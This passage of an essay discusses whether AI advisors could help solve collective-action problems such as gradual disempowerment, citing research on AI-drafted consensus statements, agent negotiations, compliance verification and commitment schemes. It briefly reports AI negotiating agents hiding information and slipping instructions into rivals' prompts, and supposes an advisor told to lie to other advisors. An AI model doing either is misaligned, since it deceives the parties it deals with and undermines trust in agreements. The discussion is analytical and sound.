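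The two patterns may apply to different people. *Human empowerment in an AI society* distinguishes power gathering in a few hands from every actor losing influence at once, as in an endless arms race. A company that lets AI run its purchasing risks losing control over purchasing, so its managers have every reason to listen to a warning about that. But the company also employs fewer people, which slightly weakens workers' bargaining power and the state's dependence on wage taxes, and hardly any of this loss falls on the company. The influence that ordinary citizens have because others need their work can therefore be depleted like a shared fish stock, and most of those citizens don't decide whether to automate anything.

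### What advisors could do besides warn

ICES gives every government the same figure in public. An AI advisor would work for one principal, answer questions at any hour and act on the principal's behalf. Working for one principal makes it less useful as a public source of facts, since two rivals' advisors may give different forecasts and neither rival can see what the other was told. But it could help make agreements, which neither an ICES table nor a letter about electricity use can do. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2025) proposes developing such tools deliberately, before more dangerous AI capabilities arrive.

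Drafting is the easiest part to test. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had small groups in Britain write down their opinions on political questions. A language model turned these into a group statement and revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. But participants gave up nothing by agreeing with a statement, whereas a fishing quota determines who gives up income.

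AI systems can also bargain fast. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran more than 100,000 negotiations between AI agents instructed by competitors from around the world. Warm, friendly agents did better overall, while domineering ones were good at taking a larger share. Some agents tried to hide information or slip instructions into the other side's prompt. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had AI agents buy and sell consumer goods for users, and some models consistently got better deals than others. A weaker state might reasonably refuse to let its advisor bargain against a stronger state's. Faster bargaining would not have solved the mackerel dispute, because the governments have had more than fifteen years to talk.

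Checking compliance may be the most valuable service AI advisors could offer, because monitoring was strongly associated with success in Ostrom's cases. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check compliance with rules on large AI projects, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programs. Much of this technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested. By contrast, Ali Dasdan argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons because it is cheaper to develop, its civilian and military uses are inseparable, and nobody can verify compliance. His paper is preliminary, and the claim about verification is too strong if training the leading models continues to take thousands of specialized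 chips, which are hard to hide.

Davidson argues that one country's AI can't confirm that another country's AI will keep a promise without inspecting its code and training data, and that the second country will refuse because the inspector might pass on what it learned. Each AI would have to be inspected before it could be trusted to inspect the other. *NDAI Agreements* (2025), by Matthew Stephenson and colleagues, suggests a possible solution. They analyze an inventor who can't sell an idea without revealing it, and show mathematically that AI agents running in a sealed, tamper-proof computer could examine the idea, settle a price and reveal nothing if the deal fell through. An inspector might work the same way, but both countries would have to trust the sealed computer.

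Finally, advisors could tell each other what their principals would do if others did the same. In the coordination version of the ten-company example, each company kept its money because it couldn't count on all nine rivals. Suppose instead that each advisor submits its principal's offer to hold back if the other nine do, and the offers take effect only when all ten have been submitted. A company then risks nothing by making the offer.

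In the social dilemma, the same arrangement works only if the offers are binding. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* analyzes countries that promise to match part of each other's emissions cuts. Such promises can lead both countries to cut more, but the model predicts no extra cuts if they can break their promises. Treaties are binding under international law, but that helps only as far as governments respect the law.

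An intent-aligned advisor is honest with its own principal, but nothing in the definition requires it to be honest with a rival's advisor. A principal who wants to free-ride could tell it to say that he is willing to cooperate when he is not. Rivals would believe the advisor only if advisors had a reputation for refusing to lie to anyone, or if an outsider could check them. Refusing to lie to anyone is a much stronger kind of honesty than Greenblatt's argument needs. Tests of cooperation between AI agents have also been discouraging so far, since most models in the GovSim simulation emptied the lake of fish.

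### Authorities that may grow weaker

Cape Town's government controlled the water supply throughout the drought, and its power to fine people did not weaken as the dams emptied. Gradual disempowerment may be different, because it could weaken the institutions that would have to stop it. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz argues that those who hand more to AI will win at the expense of those who don't, so the leaders best placed to impose limits may be the least inclined to do so.

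If so, waiting to respond until the danger is clear, as Davidson suggests, would be a mistake. A fisheries ministry that acts ten years late has fewer fish to manage but the same legal powers, whereas a government that waits that long on AI might find that its tax revenue, army and civil service depend on the systems it wants to limit.

Davidson says people could stay powerful through ownership. He suggests that the state tax AI, give everyone a sum to invest, and let them spend only the interest, so their income would no longer depend on a vote each year. A critic replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that people without wages would have nothing to fall back on if they lost their property. The critic also mentioned that Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, although the king has almost no say over it. Duvenaud made a similar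 point to Wiblin, asking how monarchs who once owned everything became figureheads. But other participants pointed out that kings lost much of their power through rebellions and beheadings, which were obvious at the time.

AI could also strengthen authorities by helping tax inspectors find hidden income or regulators read every company's records. Governments still have great power over AI companies in 2026, and Amodei and OpenAI are asking them to use it. The concern is how long that power will last. The historical cases offer little guidance on this because the harm in them did not usually weaken the enforcer.
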